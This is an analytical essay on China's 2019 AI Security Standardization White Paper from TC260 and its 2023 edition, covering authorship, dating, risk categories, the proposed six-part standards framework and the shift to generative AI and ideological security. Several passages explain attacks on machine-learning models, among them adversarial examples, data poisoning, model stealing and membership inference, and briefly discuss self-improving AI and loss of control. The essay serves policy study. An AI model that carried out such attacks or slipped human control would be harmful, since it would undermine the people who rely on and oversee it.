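# China's 2019 White Paper on AI Security Standards

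## Who wrote the white paper, and what gap was it meant to fill?

In October 2019 TC260, China's national standards committee for information security, completed its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019). TC260's Big Data Security Standards Special Working Group led the drafting. The paper reviews the security risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and the rules that then existed, finds that China had no security standard for AI itself, and proposes a framework of technical standards to fill the gap. Technical standards are written specifications shared by an industry, which may define terms, set product requirements or describe how to test products.

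### Authors and contents

The white paper has 29 institutional authors. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is listed first. Twenty-one are companies, including Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, the phone makers Oppo and Vivo, the insurer Ping An and several cybersecurity firms. The other seven are Tsinghua, Peking, Renmin and Sichuan universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two regional bodies from Shaanxi and Inner Mongolia. Many of the firms that the proposed standards would cover therefore helped write the proposal.

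IBM's Chinese arm is the only foreign-owned author of the 2019 white paper. The working group had used the same format for TC260's *大数据安全标准化白皮书（2017）* (2017), a white paper on big data security standards, which lists the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Microsoft. TC260 had opened to foreign members by then, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, a notice from USITO, a trade association of American technology companies.

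The white paper has five chapters. Chapter 1 introduces AI and its industry in China, and chapter 2 covers existing laws, policies and standards. Chapter 3 describes the risks, chapter 4 sets out the proposed framework of standards, and chapter 5 gives seven groups of recommendations. Appendix A is a table of AI-related security standards. Appendix B contains nine case studies of security practice, from Baidu, OrionStar, Tsinghua University, Yitu, IBM, Sangfor, 360, Alibaba and Huawei.

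All nine of these organisations also helped write the white paper, and the cases mostly describe their own products. Baidu presented AdvBox, a toolkit that tests whether deliberately misleading inputs cause a model to make errors. IBM described open-source software for detecting bias in data and models. Sangfor instead described the use of AI to detect cyberattacks. The appendix is a useful record of what these organisations were offering in 2019, but it is weak evidence that the products worked.

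### Date and translation

The white paper is dated October 2019, and CESI posted it on its website on 1 November. SESEC (2020), a newsletter from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, dates the "official" release to 27 December 2019, during the second of TC260's "meeting weeks" that year. This cannot have been the first publication, since the text had already been online for eight weeks. The December date may also be a mistake, because the second meeting week has fallen earlier in other years. USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao* places it in late October in one year, and SESEC (2025) places it in mid-September in 2025.

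AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper, Section 5* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, gives a third date for the proposal, 1 November 2024. That date is wrong, because the database collected the text eight days earlier.

English-language readers mostly know the white paper through a May 2020 translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which is important throughout the paper, covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "security" for protection against attackers and "safety" for protection against accidents and other harm. In a note to the translation, CSET (2019) explains that "security" suits most of the white paper and is the default wherever the choice is debatable. An English reader may therefore think the document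 is more narrowly about hackers than it is. The working group's preface lists ethics, personal safety and privacy among the challenges of AI, alongside cybersecurity and national security.

### Why TC260 took up the subject

The working group based its mandate on two statements from the highest levels of the Chinese state. One was the 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in which the government set out to build a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. By comparison, TC260 put the whole industry at about 34.4 billion yuan in 2018. The plan also called for a system to supervise and assess AI security, and for research into a framework of AI standards, including standards for cybersecurity and privacy protection.

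The other statement came from Xi Jinping. In October 2018 he told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China must identify and guard against the potential risks of AI and keep the technology secure, reliable and under control. The working group opened its preface with these remarks. It then called stronger standardisation, its own field, "the only way to ensure the security of AI", though elsewhere in the document it also discussed laws, supervision and staff training.

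TC260 had already started a project titled "Artificial Intelligence Security Standards Research" in 2018, which it described as China's first national research project on AI security standards. Its researchers studied policy and industry practice, analysed threats, collected cases from different applications and outlined a system of standards. Much of the white paper's material comes from that project. A second study, begun in 2019, covered security guidance for AI applications from design to operation.

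AI security was still a minor item for TC260. SESEC's (2019) summary of the committee's key work for that year listed data protection, industrial control systems, 5G and mobile apps, along with a target of more than 30 new national standards, but did not mention AI security.

### Three similar white papers

The title is easy to confuse with others from the same years. CESI (2018) published an *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* in January 2018. More than 30 academic and industry organisations worked on it, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of excerpts. It covers standards for AI as a whole, from terminology and chips to products, and groups security with ethics in one of its six categories. It is mainly concerned with industry. CESI argued that China and the rest of the world were starting from roughly the same point, and that fast work on standards could win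 China a leading position. CESI continued that series separately with its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021).

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another institute under the industry ministry, produced an *AI Security White Paper*. DigiChina's English *Translation* (2019) of excerpts appeared in February 2019. CAICT defined the subject more broadly than TC260 later did. It counted unemployment and threats to the political system among the risks of AI, and it included the use of AI for censorship and for monitoring public opinion in "AI security". Its plan combined standards with laws, technical methods, assessment, training and a domestic supply of key technology. CAICT also called for new AI security standards "to make up for existing gaps" several months before TC260's document appeared. In August 2019, CAICT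 published a similarly titled paper on AI and data security, *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019).

### How a Chinese standard comes about

White papers are separate from China's procedure for making standards. That procedure often starts with a research project, in which a committee studies whether a field needs standards and what they should contain. Companies do not have to follow the resulting study. If the committee decides to go ahead, the authorities approve a project to write a particular standard and give the project a plan number. The drafters then circulate a draft for comment, revise it and submit it for approval. When the standard is published, it receives a permanent number ending in the year, such as GB/T 41819-2022 for the standard on the security of facial recognition data. GB marks a mandatory national standard, and GB/T marks a recommended one.

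The steps can take years. The second edition of the white paper, TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), lists standards and the stage each had reached. A specification for assessing machine-learning algorithms, which TC260 called China's first national AI security standard, was still a draft for approval in May 2023, three and a half years after the first edition.

The 2019 white paper has no plan number or GB number, and its final chapter only makes recommendations. AGORA lists that chapter as proposed but not yet enacted, which is misleading because no procedure makes a white paper binding. The chapter could have an effect only if TC260 or a regulator later acted on it, and even then the usual result would be a GB/T standard, which is also a recommendation.

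### Existing rules abroad

Much of the second chapter covers the work of foreign governments and international bodies. The working group singled out the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law in force since May 2018, because it limits purely automated decisions about people and, in the group's reading, requires a degree of explanation that may be difficult to provide for opaque AI systems. It also noted the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, seven principles that a European Commission expert group published in April 2019. In the United States, a presidential order of February 2019 called for technical standards that reduce vulnerability to attack, and in August the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a plan for tests and measures of trustworthiness. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC had decided in October 2017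 to set up a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. One of its working groups was preparing documents on bias, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, was drafting a series of ethics standards on subjects ranging from algorithmic bias to fail-safe design.

Little of this work was finished, and China was hardly behind in lacking AI security standards, since almost nobody had them. TC260's table of SC 42's work marks only three documents as "published", all on big data. On 1 October 2019, Europe's telecommunications standards body, ETSI, announced a group on securing AI (ETSI, 2019). The group first met on 23 October, about a week before CESI put the Chinese text online. ETSI (2022) calls it the first technology standardisation group to focus on securing AI. Huawei's British arm was a founding member, so one of the white paper's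 corporate authors was working on the same problem in Europe.

### What China had, and what was missing

TC260 did have standards for particular uses of AI. It published a standard for iris recognition in 2007 and later revised it. In 2018 it added standards for fingerprint recognition and for a protocol that verifies identity from biometric features. It began a project on smart-home security in 2018 and one on smart door locks in 2019. The committee also had projects on vehicle electronics, though the working group conceded that these did not strictly count as standards for autonomous driving. There was also a larger body of standards on data security and personal information.

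TC260 reported that there were "no officially established security standards for AI itself" and none for what the translation calls "basic commonality", meaning requirements that apply to every AI system whatever its use.

A trained machine learning model can be written as a function, y = f(x), that turns an input x, such as a fingerprint scan, into an output y, such as "match" or "no match". In deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, the model consists of a network structure, which fixes how layers of simple calculations connect, and parameters, which are the numbers each layer uses in its calculations. During training, an algorithm works through many examples and adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close to the right answers. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce results from new inputs.

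The door-lock project dealt with threats to the product around the model, including counterfeit fingerprints, remote-control risks and "Tesla coil attacks", in which an electromagnetic pulse disturbs the lock's electronics. A standard for AI itself would cover how the developer checked the training data, or how the model behaves when someone tampers slightly with its input. These issues apply to a spam filter as much as to a lock, but TC260's catalogue did not address them in 2019.

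The finding holds for TC260's national standards, but a little more existed below that level. In 2018, a Chinese league of open-source AI developers produced T/CESA 1026-2018, a specification for assessing the reliability of deep-learning algorithms at each stage from requirements to operation. The China Communications Standards Association was researching the security of AI products and platforms. Otherwise, companies borrowed standards from related fields. OrionStar, a robot maker, said in its case study that it had modelled the security of its AI training platform on Chinese standards for personal information, big data services and cloud computing, and on the ISO 27001 series for information security.

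## What risks does it identify, and what does it leave out?

Chapter 3 of the white paper opens by defining AI security risk in cybersecurity terms, as the possibility that a threat exploits a weakness in an AI asset, causing an incident or affecting the people involved. The assets are data, algorithm models, infrastructure, products and services, and industry applications. The paper calls their weaknesses "hidden dangers". The chapter covers threats, then hidden dangers and their wider effects, and finally the properties a secure AI system should have.

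### Attacks

AI systems can suffer the same attacks as other computer systems, such as a flood of requests that makes a service unavailable. TC260 also identifies four types of attack that target AI, especially machine learning.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model confidently gives a wrong answer. In the white paper's example, Eykholt and colleagues made small changes to a stop sign ("parking sign" in the English translation), and a recognition system mistook it for a speed limit sign. A driverless car that made the same mistake could cause an accident. Attackers can also use adversarial examples to impersonate someone to a face or voice recognition system, which TC260 calls an imitation attack. In an evasion attack, they use them to get spam or a malicious PDF past a filter.

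In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data so that the trained model makes errors under certain conditions. The attack requires access to the data, so it works best against systems that keep learning from new material, such as recommendation systems and spam filters. Developers can reduce the risk by filtering the training data.

Model stealing usually begins with a large number of queries. The attacker trains a copy on the model's answers, or uses them to infer the model's parameters and training data. If the model is stored on a phone or a private server, the attacker may be able to recover its files directly through ordinary reverse engineering.

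The last type is an attack on the software and hardware around the model. An attacker might hijack the order in which a program runs its instructions, so that the system skips the model's calculations or ruins its training. They might also impersonate a hardware device that the system uses.

TC260 sorts the damage by three traditional aims of information security: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with anything) and availability (the system works when people need it).

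| Attack | Stage | Main damage |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Training, testing and inference | Model integrity and usability |
| Imitation and evasion | Testing and inference | Model integrity and usability |
| Data poisoning | Training | Data integrity, model availability |
| Model stealing | Inference | Confidentiality of data and model, privacy |
| Attacks on the surrounding system | No single stage; examples affect training and inference | Confidentiality and integrity of data, integrity of calculations, availability |

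The scheme is a little untidy. Imitation and evasion attacks use adversarial examples, yet they have their own row and a shorter list of stages. It is also unclear how adversarial examples at the training stage differ from data poisoning. The selection was conventional for 2019. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), an American government document that the working group summarised in the white paper's second chapter, describes how attackers can make AI systems "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". It cites adversarial examples, data poisoning and model inversion, which recovers private information from a model.

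TC260 cites no real incident for any of the four attack types. The road sign example was a research demonstration. The real incidents in the chapter mostly involve careless data handling or criminals using AI as a tool.

### Hidden dangers in models and data

The white paper then lists five groups of hidden dangers, beginning with algorithm models. A model may fail in conditions its training data did not cover, and changes in light, angle or contrast can be enough to cause errors in an image recognition system. A model may also pick up bias from its designers or its data, which TC260 considers especially serious where algorithms help to assess criminals, borrowers or job applicants. Deep learning models have millions or even billions of parameters, so developers struggle to explain the models' decisions.

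The working group also states that more accurate models are generally less robust, meaning they are more vulnerable to adversarial examples. It says that robustness varies linearly with the logarithm of the error rate. Under this relationship, halving a model's error rate reduces its robustness by the same amount, whatever the starting point.

The endnote for this claim cites the road sign paper, Eykholt and colleagues' *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). This is an odd source, because researchers would have to compare many models of different accuracy to establish such a rule, and the paper is about physical attacks on image classifiers. The working group probably attached the wrong reference. The rule needs another source before readers can rely on it.

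The section on data covers risks from collection to transfer. Developers need large and varied datasets, so they tend to collect too much. They may also use data in ways that people never agreed to, for example by putting a public research dataset into a commercial product. Someone who later withdraws consent has little recourse, because the model has already learned from the data. TC260 also mentions a Swedish high school that the country's data regulator fined 200,000 kronor in August 2019 for recording attendance with facial recognition.

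Processing the data creates further problems. A company that merges outside data with its own may make anonymous people identifiable again. Many companies hire contractors to label training data by hand, and those workers can see, leak or contaminate the original data.

The largest incident in the chapter is a leak at SenseNets, a Chinese facial recognition company. In February 2019 it emerged that the company had exposed information on more than 2.5 million people, mainly because it had not put a password on an internal database. SenseNets held the data because of its AI work, but a basic rule of database security would have prevented the leak.

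### Infrastructure, applications and abuse

TC260 defines infrastructure as the software and hardware that AI products rely on, including software frameworks, computing facilities and sensors. Chinese security companies had repeatedly found vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and Caffe, two frameworks for building models. The working group adds that open-source communities often overlook security.

The infrastructure list also includes systems that operate in environments too complex to test fully, systems that keep learning after deployment and may behave unpredictably, and systems whose safety depends on how different people react to them. None of these problems is a fault in a chip or a framework. Unpredictable learning belongs with algorithm models, because learning changes the model.

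The working group probably borrowed these items. They match, almost word for word, three of the four challenges in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which NITRD, the US government's programme for coordinating computing research, published in October 2016. The white paper gives no source for them, and the working group may have found the list in a later document. The white paper omits the remaining challenge, "goal misspecification", in which the goals that programmers give a system differ from the ones they intended.

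Because of the misfiling, TC260 left out systems that keep learning when it worked out which infrastructure standards China needed. It did mention flaws in frameworks and conventional software and hardware risks.

Applications inherit all the dangers of the technology they are built on and add new points of entry. Driverless cars have debugging ports, operating systems and cloud connections, any of which may be vulnerable. An attacker who takes apart a smart speaker can plant a back door in its memory chip, then listen in or take control of the device. For biometric systems, TC260 describes threats at each step, from presenting a fake sample to the sensor to tampering with the threshold for deciding whether two samples match.

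The fifth group, abuse, mostly concerns people who use AI to harm others. In 2017, criminals in Zhejiang, Hubei and elsewhere used synthetic speech to pose as their victims' relatives. In 2018, a team at Northwest University built a program that could solve a website's verification code within 0.05 seconds, after fine-tuning on only 500 codes. TC260 also expects AI to automate cyberattacks that once needed many skilled people, and to help criminals target and conceal harmful information.

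The white paper quotes a draft international standard that defines "misuse" as relying on AI too much, "disuse" as relying on it too little, and "abuse" as building systems without enough respect for users' interests. It makes little use of these broader terms, and its own examples, such as face swapping, forged handwriting and voice mimicry, are about deception.

### Effects on society

TC260 names five areas that AI may affect: national security, social ethics, cybersecurity, personal safety and privacy. It discusses three of them at length.

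Under national security, the White Paper covers weapons that find and strike targets automatically, the use of personal data to sway public opinion, and the risk that AI-assisted intelligence work will expose state secrets. It presents AI weapons as a threat to national defence, but also predicts that military AI will speed up combat and improve fighting ability.

In its discussion of social ethics, the working group acknowledges research that questions fears of mass unemployment, but still expects AI to increase inequality in the long run, with the least educated workers losing most. It also suggests that very obliging companion robots could reduce people's need for one another. It asks who should be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis or a car crash caused by AI, and whether AI should have legal rights, but leaves both questions open.

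The personal safety risks include faulty or hacked medical devices and vehicles, and autonomous weapons. The chapter mentions "killer bees", small weapons that would use facial recognition to pick targets. TC260 writes that such weapons will be "a grave threat to our personal safety and freedom" if they can choose whom to kill.

The working group does not rank these risks in the chapter. The definition of risk refers to possibility, but the group does not estimate how likely any event is or compare how much harm different events would do. A standards committee with limited time could not tell from the chapter whether to start with poisoned data or smart speakers. However, in the final chapter, which AGORA reproduces, the working group recommended a future catalogue of "highly dangerous" risks.

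### Principles and attributes

The chapter ends with three principles and eight security attributes. "Human orientation" means AI should serve human well-being, dignity and basic rights. "Parity of authority and responsibility" means designers and operators must answer for their systems' results, with records and audits to help hold them accountable. "Classification" means standards can vary with a technology's maturity and each field's needs.

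The attributes are more specific, and TC260 explicitly pairs several of them with the hidden dangers they address: fairness with bias, transparency with black boxes, robustness with algorithm flaws, and controllability with abuse. It considers the traditional protections broadly sufficient for data, privacy, software and hardware. The other pairings below follow from its definitions.

| Attribute | Meaning | Danger it answers |
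|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Unauthorised people cannot obtain models or data | Model stealing, data leaks |
| Integrity | Nobody can tamper with, replace or forge any part of the system | Data poisoning, tampering |
| Availability | Users can reach the system, and it recovers quickly after an incident | Denial of service |
| Controllability | People can control AI assets, verify how they work and predict what they do | Abuse |
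| Robustness | The system keeps performing under interference or harsh conditions | Algorithm flaws, adversarial examples |
| Transparency | People can see how the system works and trace its decisions | Black boxes |
| Fairness | Diverse design teams and representative data prevent discriminatory results | Algorithmic bias |
| Privacy | Developers follow rules such as clear purpose, consent and minimum use | Excessive collection, misuse of personal data |

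TC260 assigns ethical dangers to the principle of human orientation instead of to an attribute, and that principle is much harder to test than an attribute. An engineer can measure how often a model fails on altered images, but no comparable test would show whether a product serves human well-being. The white paper therefore lists job losses and growing inequality as effects of AI without giving standards writers anything to check.

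### Is AI security part of cybersecurity?

TC260 states that AI security "is still a part of cybersecurity" and bases its definition on the one in China's Cybersecurity Law. It defines AI security as taking the necessary measures to prevent attacks, intrusions, interference, destruction, illegal use and accidents, so that an AI system runs stably and reliably. The system should also follow the principles of human orientation and matched responsibility, and maintain its integrity, confidentiality, availability, robustness, transparency, fairness and privacy.

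The claim fits much of the chapter. Stolen models, poisoned data and unprotected databases are recognisably cybersecurity problems, and the word "accidents" covers failures that involve no attacker. The claim also suited TC260, whose field was information security. But a hiring model can discriminate even when it runs stably and nobody attacks it. The working group could include this case only by adding fairness to the definition, which stretches "cybersecurity" well beyond its usual meaning. A factory robot that replaces workers exactly as its owner intended still falls outside the definition. CAICT also counted unemployment as a risk, but its definition was broad enough to cover all the risks it listed.

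The definition also names only seven of the eight attributes. It omits controllability, although that is TC260's stated answer to abuse. This may be an oversight. The working group seems to have started from the three attributes in the Cybersecurity Law's definition (integrity, confidentiality and availability) and added the newer concerns. Controllability was an older attribute but was not in the law's definition, so it could easily have been overlooked.

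The omission is still strange, because the preface quotes Xi Jinping's call to keep AI under control. The white paper also lists by name the eight principles issued in June 2019 by the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), a national expert committee on AI governance, and one of them is "secure and controllable".

### Advanced AI

The most disputed passage in the chapter concerns "emergence" (涌现性) and "autonomy". Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, cites it in *State of AI Safety in China* (2023) and reads it as showing that TC260 worried that emergence could worsen the black-box problem and that autonomy could lead to algorithmic "self-improvement". AI safety researchers often use that term for a system that rewrites its own software to become more capable, possibly repeatedly. If this reading is right, a Chinese standards body was discussing one of the field's central long-term worries in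 2019.

The claim about emergence is accurate, since TC260 uses the word for complex behaviour that arises from simple rules, so that nobody can trace a result to a single cause. The claim about autonomy is doubtful. TC260 writes, in CSET's translation, that deep learning algorithms "can learn and evolve" from large amounts of unlabelled data without programmers stepping in, which describes ordinary training. The passage also refers to "today's weak AI", meaning systems built for particular tasks.

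Some of the difference may come from translation, since a Chinese phrase for evolving by oneself could also be translated as "self-improvement". The context still favours the narrower reading. The passage comes under a heading about explaining algorithms' decisions, and the only harm it mentions is that algorithms become black boxes. Its source is a 2017 article on the complexity and ethics of algorithms by Liu Jinyang in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Nothing in the passage suggests that a system might grow more capable than its makers intended or escape their control.

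The chapter has no category for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. TC260 does mention "uncontrollable security risks" under abuse, but then discusses people who apply AI in harmful ways. Controllability includes predictability, but its stated purpose is to prevent abuse. The item on unpredictable learning comes closest, but it covers only behaviour that may be hard to foresee.

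The first chapter suggests a reason. It describes artificial general intelligence, which it defines as self-aware AI at the human level, as "still in its infancy", and argues that deep learning suits narrow tasks with plenty of data but is not a route to general intelligence. Given this view, the working group could reasonably put door locks and facial recognition first.

That explains the priorities better than it explains the complete absence. NITRD also reported in 2016 that most researchers thought general AI was decades away, but its plan still included a short section on systems that might improve themselves. It called for research into ways to confine such systems during testing, check that they still follow their designers' goals, and teach them human values.

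The working group knew of these ideas, but the white paper mentions them only in its survey of other people's work and leaves them out of its risk map. Its summary of American policy mentions long-term AI security and "value adjustments", apparently the translator's phrase for value alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human ones. The survey also lists the 2017 Asilomar principles, which include value alignment and human control, and the principles of China's National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会), the last of which calls for continued research into the potential risks of more advanced AI.

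Later Chinese documents did take up the subject. The newsletter AI Safety in China found "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. According to the newsletter, a major state-affiliated think tank has since ranked the risks, making loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

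## What standards did it propose, and what did the 2023 edition change?

In chapter 4 of the 2019 white paper, the working group turned these risks into a list of standards for China to write. It compared its risk analysis with existing standards, using the divisions of AI technology in CESI's 2018 white paper. It then arranged the missing standards in a six-part framework.

### The six parts

| Part | Standards it would contain |
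|---|---|
| Foundations | Terms and concepts, a reference architecture, basic security requirements |
| Data, algorithms and models | Dataset security, privacy protection, trustworthiness of models |
| Technology and systems | Open-source frameworks, security engineering, computing facilities, protective technologies |
| Management and services | Risk management, supply chains, day-to-day operations, capabilities of service providers |
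| Testing and evaluation | Assessment of models, systems and applications, and the indicators that testers use |
| Products and applications | Smart speakers, door locks, customer service, financial and other risk control, driverless cars |

The foundational standards would give the other standards a common vocabulary. A reference architecture describes, in general terms, an AI system's components, the people and organisations responsible for them, and how they fit together. Drafters of later standards could use it to specify which component a requirement covers. The basic requirements would apply to any AI system, so they come closest to the "basic commonality" standards that China lacked.

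The part on data, algorithms and models covers the issues most distinctive to machine learning. Dataset standards would cover data quality and labelling. Privacy standards would cover only problems common to AI, such as recovering personal data from a trained model, because TC260 already had general standards on personal information. Standards for trustworthy models would cover robustness, explainability and bias, and would require a model to recover after extreme situations.

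Standards for technology and systems would apply to the software and hardware that AI runs on, from frameworks like TensorFlow to AI chips. They would also cover protective techniques, including face-swap detection and federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Management standards would cover staff, suppliers and emergencies once a service is running.

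Some dangers appear in several parts of the framework. For adversarial examples, one standard could require a robust model, another could describe ways to resist the attack, and a third could explain how to test the result. This division is reasonable because developers and testers need different instructions, but the standards would have to use the same definitions, so the working group had good reason to want the foundational standards early.

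The framework has no separate part on ethics. It covers bias under trustworthy models, and the working group separately recommended research into how standards could put ethical principles into practice. The framework has no standard on unemployment or autonomous weapons, although chapter 3 discusses both.

### An example: data poisoning

If an attacker slips spam labelled as ordinary mail into the examples a company uses to train a spam filter, the filter learns to let similar messages through.

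In its analysis of needs, TC260 lists data poisoning, model theft and attacks that extract training data among the problems that research should address first. It concludes that standards should protect datasets throughout their life cycle. The framework therefore includes a dataset security standard, which would set out how the company should manage its data and control labelling.

A test would then show whether the company's controls work. A tester could, for example, plant 100 false labels in a copy of the dataset and count how many the company's checks catch. The tester would also need a passing score, but the white paper doesn't set one or describe any particular test. The working group asked for dataset security tests to be prioritized, yet its framework names assessment standards only for models, systems and applications.

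The link between risks and standards is clear, but it lacks the detail a company or tester could use, which drafters of the individual standards would have to supply. A 2024 draft on training data for generative AI aims to reduce data poisoning, according to SESEC's *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*.

### The seven recommendations

Chapter 5 contains seven groups of recommendations:

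1. Plan the whole system of AI security standards, and study how to apply ethical principles.
2. Speed up standards in key areas.
3. Try out standards in pilot companies and use the results to improve them.
4. Train specialists in AI security and standards.
5. Take part in international standardisation and increase China's influence there.
6. Set up an early-warning mechanism for highly dangerous AI risks "as soon as possible".
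7. Use standards to support government supervision, including supervision of supply chains.

Most of this would suit a white paper on almost any new technology. The second, sixth and seventh groups are more specific.

### Which standards should come first?

The working group proposed a priority rule, translated into English as "emergency use first, driven by safety incidents". It recommended starting with mature applications that have urgent security needs, and developing product standards before standards for whole fields of application. TC260's existing projects on door locks and smart homes could inform both.

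The rule is practical because a committee can learn what went wrong from a real incident, and a mature industry has working methods that a standard can describe. But Chinese standards can take years to write, so a committee that waits for an incident may publish its standard long after the damage is done. The rule also favours familiar problems, such as leaked data and voice fraud, over the attacks on AI models for which TC260 had cited no real incidents.

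The working group named seven standards as priorities:

- a reference framework for AI security
- a standard for keeping datasets secure
- a standard for secure data labelling
- a standard for trustworthy machine-learning models
- a standard for the security of open-source frameworks
- a guide to securing AI applications
- requirements for the capabilities of service providers

This list only partly follows the rule. The data standards fit it, because outside contractors were already handling large amounts of sensitive data. A reference framework does not respond to any incident, though other standards depend on it. None of the seven standards is for a specific product, even though chapter 4 suggests starting with door locks, smart speakers and automated customer service.

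Three of the seven standards belong to the part on data, algorithms and models, and none belong to the part on testing and evaluation. The working group wanted research on risk assessment to proceed at the same time, and it could have included assessment methods in those seven standards. Still, a company could have received several sets of requirements before anyone had agreed how to check them.

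### Early warning and supply chains

The early-warning proposal has three steps. The first is to review AI technologies, products and applications that could cause high-impact security problems, and list the risks in a classified catalogue. The second is to plan how to issue warnings suited to each technology or product. The third is to write new standards that explain how to identify, analyse and deal with the most dangerous risks.

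The catalogue would partly make up for the weakness of an incident-driven rule, because it could include dangers that have not yet caused harm. It would also give the committee the ranking missing from chapter 3. But TC260 does not define "highly dangerous" or give an example of an entry. It also does not say who would run the catalogue, who would receive a warning, or whether the recipient would have to act on it.

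The supply-chain proposal is more specific about who would use it. The working group wanted procurement requirements for AI in telecommunications, energy, transport, power, finance and other industries, with trials in key areas. Party and government departments could then use the results to manage their suppliers. The matching standard in the framework would "ensure the supply security of AI production factors", which suggests the group was worried about losing access to components as well as tampering.

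More generally, the group wanted the government to monitor AI from development to sale. This was meant to prevent illegal use and use outside a system's intended purpose.

### Missing details

The white paper sets no thresholds for properties such as model robustness, no deadlines for the seven priority standards, and no penalties for companies that ignore them. It also does not assign the standards to particular drafters.

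Some of this is normal, since thresholds usually belong in the individual standards and a white paper is not binding. The lack of a timetable is harder to excuse in a document that calls for urgent action. Nine months later, five government departments included dates in their guidelines for a national system of AI standards. They wanted preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, and an initial system of standards covering data, algorithms, systems and services by 2023. The guidelines covered AI as a whole, so the dates did not commit TC260 to any of its seven priorities.

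### The 2023 edition

The same working group issued a second edition in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A third-party website has reposted the full text, and two outside sources support the copy's authenticity. That July, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2023) listed an AI security standardisation white paper from TC260 among the headlines of its China newsletter. In November, Xu (2023), in *China AI Laws and Regulations, policies and Standards 2023*, described the white paper as the working group's output and listed the same five chapter subjects.

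The second edition has 20 institutional authors, down from 29. Eleven had worked on the first, counting subsidiaries of the same company. CESI again comes first, and IBM's Chinese arm is still the only foreign-owned author. The newcomers include the facial recognition company SenseTime, the chip designer Enflame and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies make up 11 of the 20, compared with 21 of the 29 in the first edition.

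TC260 also changed its view of general AI, which it had treated as a distant prospect in 2019. In the 2023 edition, it reported that models with tens of billions of parameters had near-human abilities in language, reasoning and planning, and that this had led people to believe general AI might be coming. It expected general-purpose applications to become the base of a new AI industry, with specialised ones around them.

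### Six risks

The second edition replaces the long 2019 risk map with six headings.

The first is the use of customers' data for training. People tend to relax when they talk to a chatbot, so they may reveal private information, and employees may paste in trade secrets. If the provider trains on those conversations, the information could leak. TC260 noted that some European countries had begun to ban ChatGPT and similar applications over such concerns.

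Models had become harder to explain because they were larger and more complex. Some researchers were trying to use AI to explain large models, but there was still no agreed way to judge whether a model was explainable. On reliability, the working group argued that training data could never cover every unusual situation, which it considered a major obstacle to driverless cars and fully automated surgery.

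The paper illustrated misuse with everyday examples from China, such as property managers who forced residents to use facial recognition at the gate and apps that kept showing people similar content. It also mentioned fraud and extortion using fake video, images and audio.

Models and training data had become expensive core assets, which made them more attractive to thieves. The working group mentioned model stealing and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Poor controls on labelling and storage could make theft easier.

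The last risk is "network ideological security" (网络意识形态安全), meaning the protection of approved political and social values online. The preface puts this first among the new risks of generative AI, ahead of data security and personal information.

Loss of control is not among the six. Controllability also no longer has its own entry in the list of security attributes, although the definition of transparency includes keeping AI "controllable" during its development, and explainability is supposed to make AI easier for people to manage.

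### How a model acquires values

TC260 bases its argument about ideology on the way developers train chatbots. A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, and developers then adjust it with human help. The working group describes three stages:

1. People write a large number of example conversations, and developers train the model on them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt. People rank the answers, and developers use the rankings to train a separate scoring model.
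3. The scoring model rewards the language model for answers that people would probably rank highly. The language model gradually learns to produce more of them.

AI developers usually call the last two stages reinforcement learning from human feedback. The aim is to make answers correct, useful and harmless. But the people who write and rank the answers have opinions. If they consistently prefer one side's account of a disputed border, for example, the scoring model will give that account higher scores and the language model will tend to repeat it.

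The working group says people find a model more human and acceptable when it has absorbed some political and moral ideas. But countries disagree on many political and moral questions, so a model that suits one country may conflict with opinions in another. The group concludes that using a model whose values go against China's social consensus and public morals could harm the country's ideological security.

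TC260 clearly had American models in mind. In the policy chapter, it writes that American companies build their country's laws, safety principles and mainstream values into their products through specially chosen training data, automatic content filters and hidden instructions that guide each conversation.

The argument is right that human feedback affects how a model answers political questions, but a model can also pick up opinions from its training text before anyone ranks its answers. The political part of the argument depends on a "social consensus" that the working group does not define, so a test of ideological security would need someone to decide which answers are acceptable. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* later included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system.

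The 2019 edition warned that people might use AI to influence politics by targeting voters or imitating a speaker's voice. In the 2023 edition, political influence could also come from an ordinary person using a foreign chatbot as its maker intended.

### What disappeared

The second edition has 23 numbered pages, compared with almost 60 in the first. It drops the nine case studies, the early-warning mechanism, the catalogue of highly dangerous risks, and the discussions of autonomous weapons and job losses.

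The working group said it was building on the 2019 edition, so these omissions do not prove that it had changed its mind. It is still surprising that the group dropped the early-warning proposal when it thought AI's security problems had become more complex. The group still had some interest in ranking risks. In its summary of the European Union's proposed AI Act, it called assessing a system's risk level a central and difficult part of the law, and the group's own catalogue would have faced the same difficulty.

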